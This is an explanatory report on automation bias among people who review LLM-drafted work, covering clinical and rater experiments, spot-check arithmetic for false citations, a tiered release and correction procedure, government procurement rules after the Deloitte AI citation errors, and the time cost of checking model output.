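Training in AI doesn't prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% consulted them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free recommendations. The scores cover all six cases, so the drop on the three with errors in their recommendations was probably about twice as large.

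Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of the inexperienced ones fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

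An organisation can miss this effect if it measures only how often its reviewers are right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions, with at least three raters per question. When the raters saw a model's three best answers in random order, their overall accuracy was 61.7%, close to the 62.5% they achieved without help. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that the model got wrong when tested alone, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. The raters were not professionals, and the researchers did not design the comparison to prove cause and effect.

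A model's answer can also stop people from admitting ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions on which the AI advice was always wrong. Almost nobody who had the advice available declined to answer. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, but their confidence was nearly twice as high.

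All these experiments gave wrong advice far more often than a good model does, so their figures don't show how often reviewers miss errors in ordinary work. Experts doing their own job are also better at resisting wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four, and all four had experts doing realistic tasks. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessing tissue samples dropped a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and a wrong judgement for the AI's correct one in only 29. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a hospital trial, found no sign in physicians' notes that they had copied the chatbot's assessments.

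The choice of reviewer therefore matters, and a department should choose someone who knows flood planning over someone who knows chatbots. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote code, sometimes with a defect that caused no visible failure. They fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second. People who rated their programming skills higher did better, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

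Fluent prose may make the problem worse. In June 2026 an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* warned that analysts may give generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and may accept them uncritically when short of time. The article did not measure this effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

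### Warnings, explanations and time

A general warning seems to have little effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students diagnosed three cases and then saw advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that disagreed with them. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so changing a diagnosis wasn't necessarily a mistake, and the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

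Warnings about particular answers work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them on 72 physicians. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. Such a light may also be green when the other models share the error.

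According to *PaperTrail* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could verify made them rely less on wrong ones. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. For a report, this favours asking the model for the exact passage and page behind each claim rather than for an explanation of its reasoning.

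In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure led to larger errors when the experts gave up a correct judgement, but it did not change how often they did so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. A review form will therefore encourage approval if approving a claim takes one click and rejecting it takes a written paragraph.

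*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on an AI system if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. A reviewer can check each claim against the source and label it before looking at an automatic verifier's verdict. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors also helped in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, though participants with AI still declined to answer far less often than people without it.

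### Why spot checks mislead

Organisations often save time by checking a few of a report's citations and releasing the report if those are sound. Suppose 3 of a report's 60 citations are false and a reviewer picks 10 at random. The chance that the first is sound is 57/60. If it is, the chance that the second is sound is 56/59, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 57% chance that all ten are sound, so the reviewer has only a 43% chance of finding a false citation.

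| Citations checked, out of 60 | Chance of finding at least one of the three | Chance that at least one stays in the report if the reviewer corrects only those found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | More than 99% |
| 20 | 71% | 97% |
| 30 | 88% | 88% |
| 45 | 99% | 59% |
| 57 | Almost 100% | 14% |
| 60 | 100% | 0% |

Suppose three of a report's 60 citations are false. A reviewer who checks 30 at random will probably find at least one of the three, but is equally likely to miss at least one. For a 95% chance of finding all three, the reviewer would have to check 59. A spot check can therefore show that a report needs a full check, but correcting only the errors it finds doesn't make the report safe to release.

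A sample with no false citations can still come from a list with many. If 14 of the 60 citations were false, a random ten would all be sound about 5% of the time, so ten sound citations can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, that nearly a quarter of the list is false. This calculation assumes that the ten were chosen at random. A reviewer who checks the first ten, or the ten with working links, learns little about the others.

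Even a full check can miss errors, because a reviewer may read the right passage and still accept a false claim. A reviewer who recognises 80% of false claims has a 51% chance of catching all three in a report that contains three. Adding an equally good reviewer whose misses are independent of the first's would raise this to 88%.

A department can estimate how many errors a reviewer misses by planting 10 errors in a copy of a draft. If the reviewer finds 8 of them along with 12 real errors, the draft probably contains about 15 real errors, 3 of which the reviewer missed. This estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones.

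### When to check everything

Whether an item is worth checking depends on how likely it is to be wrong, what an error would cost and how long the check takes. If the reviewer would recognise any error, the rule is:

> check if: chance of an error × extra cost of finding it after release > cost of checking

If a citation takes three minutes to check and has a 5% chance of being false, the break-even point is 3 ÷ 0.05, or 60 minutes. The citation is worth checking if an error would take more than an extra hour of staff time to deal with after release. If the same is true of all 60 citations, the reviewer should check them all. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the break-even point rises to 50 hours, and a full check is worthwhile only when an error would have serious consequences.

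A random sample helps estimate the error rate, but an organisation needs to check many items before it can rely on a low estimate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works this out for whole drafts by modelling checking as a search. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair before release, but 600 minutes to deal with afterwards. Checking then saves time if more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts contain an error.

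To show with 95% confidence that a model does better than this, a department would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors. At two reports a week, that would take more than three years. The supplier would probably have replaced the model by then, so few departments will ever have enough evidence to stop checking important reports.

### A release procedure

An organisation can decide how thoroughly to check a report based on how serious the consequences of an error would be. The person who commissions the report should choose the level of checking before drafting begins, because a team facing a deadline will be tempted to choose the lowest. No experiment has tested the whole procedure below, but its parts follow from the arithmetic and the evidence on automation bias.

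| Consequence of an error | Example | What to check | Who checks | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | Internal background note | Every citation and figure, and a random sample of other claims | The author | The author |
| Costly to reverse | Published report or advice on a grant | Every citation, figure and quotation, and every claim that supports a conclusion | A colleague who didn't work on the draft | The head of the unit |
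| Irreversible, or harmful to people | Safety rule, benefit penalty or draft law | Every claim, and whether the draft omits options or evidence | A colleague, and an expert who wrote down an answer before seeing the draft | The senior official responsible for the advice |

At the two higher levels, any of these faults should block release:

- a source that nobody can find
- an unsupported or only partly supported claim behind a conclusion
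- a figure that the reviewer can't recompute from the original numbers
- a false citation in a sample, until someone has checked the whole list
- a change to the text after the check, until someone has checked the change

Before release, someone should compare the checked version with the final file. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* reports that the people who wrote Newfoundland and Labrador's ten-year education plan say its AI-generated errors probably entered the text within government, after they had submitted their draft. A search for marks left by software takes seconds and can reveal the use of AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, The Washington Post found a marker from OpenAI's citation tool in dozens of footnotes in the US children's health assessment.

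The signature should commit a named person to something specific, such as "I have seen the completed claim table, and no blocking fault remains." *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a principle that responsibility must trace back to a person who understood the system's behaviour and could influence it. By that standard, an official who receives the report an hour before publication and has no power to delay it can't meaningfully sign.

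The record should contain the final text, the requests given to the model, the model's name and version, copies of the sources, and a table listing each claim, its label, and the initials of whoever assigned the label. It should also list everyone who received the report.

### Reaching people who have already acted

Suppose the department publishes the Estonian flood briefing with the false statement that the ministry offers every municipality up to €40,000 to write a plan. A town of 12,000 people pays a consultant to prepare its application. A week later, someone notices that the offer covers only municipalities with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants. If the department just replaces the file on its website, the town may not find out until the ministry rejects the application.

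The person who signed the report should contact everyone on the distribution list directly and ask them to forward the correction to anyone they sent the report to. The correction should give the old sentence, the new sentence and the conclusions that the change affects. ENISA's log entry, "References edited", gives none of these. Recipients should reply to say whether they have acted on the error. Whoever made a decision that relied on it should then confirm or reconsider that decision in writing.

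If a correction removes the only support for a recommendation, the department should withdraw the recommendation while it looks for other evidence. A correction to a published report should appear at the report's original address, so that people who follow an old link see it.

### What existing rules require

The government of Newfoundland and Labrador already required people to check AI-generated information when The Independent found false citations in Deloitte's health workforce plan in November 2025. Its policy, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), took effect that April and covers employees, contractors and consultants. They must validate the accuracy of any AI-generated information before using it and note that AI produced it. They are responsible for its accuracy and may face disciplinary action, but the policy doesn't specify what validation involves, who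 else must check or what record to keep.

The Independent reports that the province began adding AI provisions to its contract templates ten days after the findings were published, and that new forms followed in January 2026. Bidders must now declare "all intended or potential uses" of AI. The province can assess the risks before or after awarding the contract and require the supplier to disable AI features. According to the responsible minister, it can also refuse or modify a proposed use and audit the supplier.

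Other governments make similar requests. Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors* reports that Canada's federal procurement department requires suppliers to disclose AI use in advance. Alberta asks companies to document their use of AI in case of an audit and to be able to explain it, according to the Canadian news outlet CKOM. Australia's model clauses go further and require sellers to get the agency's written approval before using an AI system. The law firm Mallesons advises agencies to think about how the clauses would work in practice before copying them into contracts.

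A client learns little from disclosure alone. Raconteur reports a survey by Britain's Management Consultancies Association in which 76% of firms said they used AI for research and information gathering. If most bidders tick "yes", the answer won't help a client find the passages that need checking. A declaration made before the contract also can't reliably cover decisions made late in the work, as when Deloitte's Australian staff had a model complete their citations. A better clause would require a second declaration on delivery, along with the passage behind each cited claim, and would let the client withhold the final payment until it has checked them.

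Professional bodies can enforce their own standards. Chartered Professional Accountants N.L. was investigating Deloitte's use of AI in the health report when The Independent described the new clauses. But a watchdog had no power to investigate the matter, as Brake (2026) reported in August in *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI*. The American intelligence directive on analytic standards covers evidence more fully than the Newfoundland rules do, but it applies to intelligence analysts, so a client who wants a consultancy to meet the same standards has to write them into the contract.

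### What checking costs

When OpenAI announced GDPval, its test of professional tasks, it said that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that the gain reported in the GDPval paper is much smaller once an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures. The speedup for GPT-5 was then 1.12 to 1.39 times, or 11% to 28% less time. Experts should have less to redo with newer models, which fail less often, but review time would have limited GPT-5's speedup to 3.6 times even if it had never failed.

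Measuring only the time a model saves can hide a drop in quality. Lijo cites a study in which consultants using a model were 25% faster on tasks that suited it. On a task chosen because the model handled it badly, they were also faster than colleagues without the model, but 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

Lijo therefore proposes reporting the time saved together with the extra errors that reach the reader. Dividing the first by the second gives the cost of an error at which the tool stops being worthwhile. In an invented example, an analyst takes 24 hours to write a briefing by hand. With a model, the work takes 18 hours:

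| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Writing the request and reading the draft | 1 |
| Checking that 60 sources exist, at 3 minutes each | 3 |
| Checking 200 claims, at 3 minutes each | 10 |
| Repairing the errors | 4 |

Using the model saves six hours per briefing. If 15 in 100 of the assisted briefings still contain a serious error, compared with 10 in 100 of those written by hand, using the model is worthwhile only if an error does less harm than losing 6 ÷ 0.05, or 120, hours of work. Skipping the check of the 200 claims would save another ten hours. But if serious errors then rose from 15 to 50 in 100, skipping it would be worthwhile only if an error did less harm than losing 10 ÷ 0.35, or about 29, hours of work.

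Reviewers who trust a model too much may make this trade without realising it. Lijo tested AI reviewers on AI-written briefs based on company filings. When the reviewer knew the drafting model's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was a tenth of that, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment didn't involve people, but the result should concern organisations that have one model review another's work.

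Better tools can reduce how much staff have to review. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which looks at regulated firms, calculates that staff have to review everything from a tool that gives no sign of its confidence. If the tool cites sources and states its confidence, they can keep errors within a set limit by reviewing 49% of its output. This worked in 17 of 20 configurations, so a department should test the tool on its own reports first. When the tool also verified its own work, the share fell to 44%, but the tool took 2.3 times as long and errors exceeded the limit.

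Review time can be hard to predict. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) notes that a short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be quick to check. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, found that effort shifted from writing a text to making it safe to send to clients. The businesses saved time only if they could trace the evidence before the deadline.

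### When to do without a model

A model saves little time when the reviewer has to read all the sources anyway. The Estonian briefing is based mainly on a 60-municipality survey and a staffing list. An analyst who reads both closely enough to check a two-page draft could write the two pages in a few more hours, and would understand the evidence better when the minister asked questions.

A department should avoid using a model when nobody available can judge its output. *HAIF* (2026) argues that organisations adopt AI to spare their most skilled people, but need those same people to check what it produces. If the only flood specialist is on leave, the department can't responsibly release a flood briefing written by a model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to corroborate, so the reports that are hardest to check may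 also get the least critical review.

Deadlines and secrecy can also rule out using a model. If a minister needs advice in an hour and a wrong answer could hurt someone, three sentences from a specialist that include what they don't know are safer than ten unchecked pages from a model. In Newfoundland and Labrador, government staff may not put government information into publicly available AI tools, and they may put cabinet records into an AI system only if the Cabinet Secretariat explicitly authorises it.

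A department can still get some of the benefit if the analyst writes the briefing from the sources and a model then checks it for arithmetic errors, missing evidence and unsupported claims. If the model invents an objection, the analyst wastes a few minutes looking into it, but no false claim enters the briefing unless the analyst puts it there.
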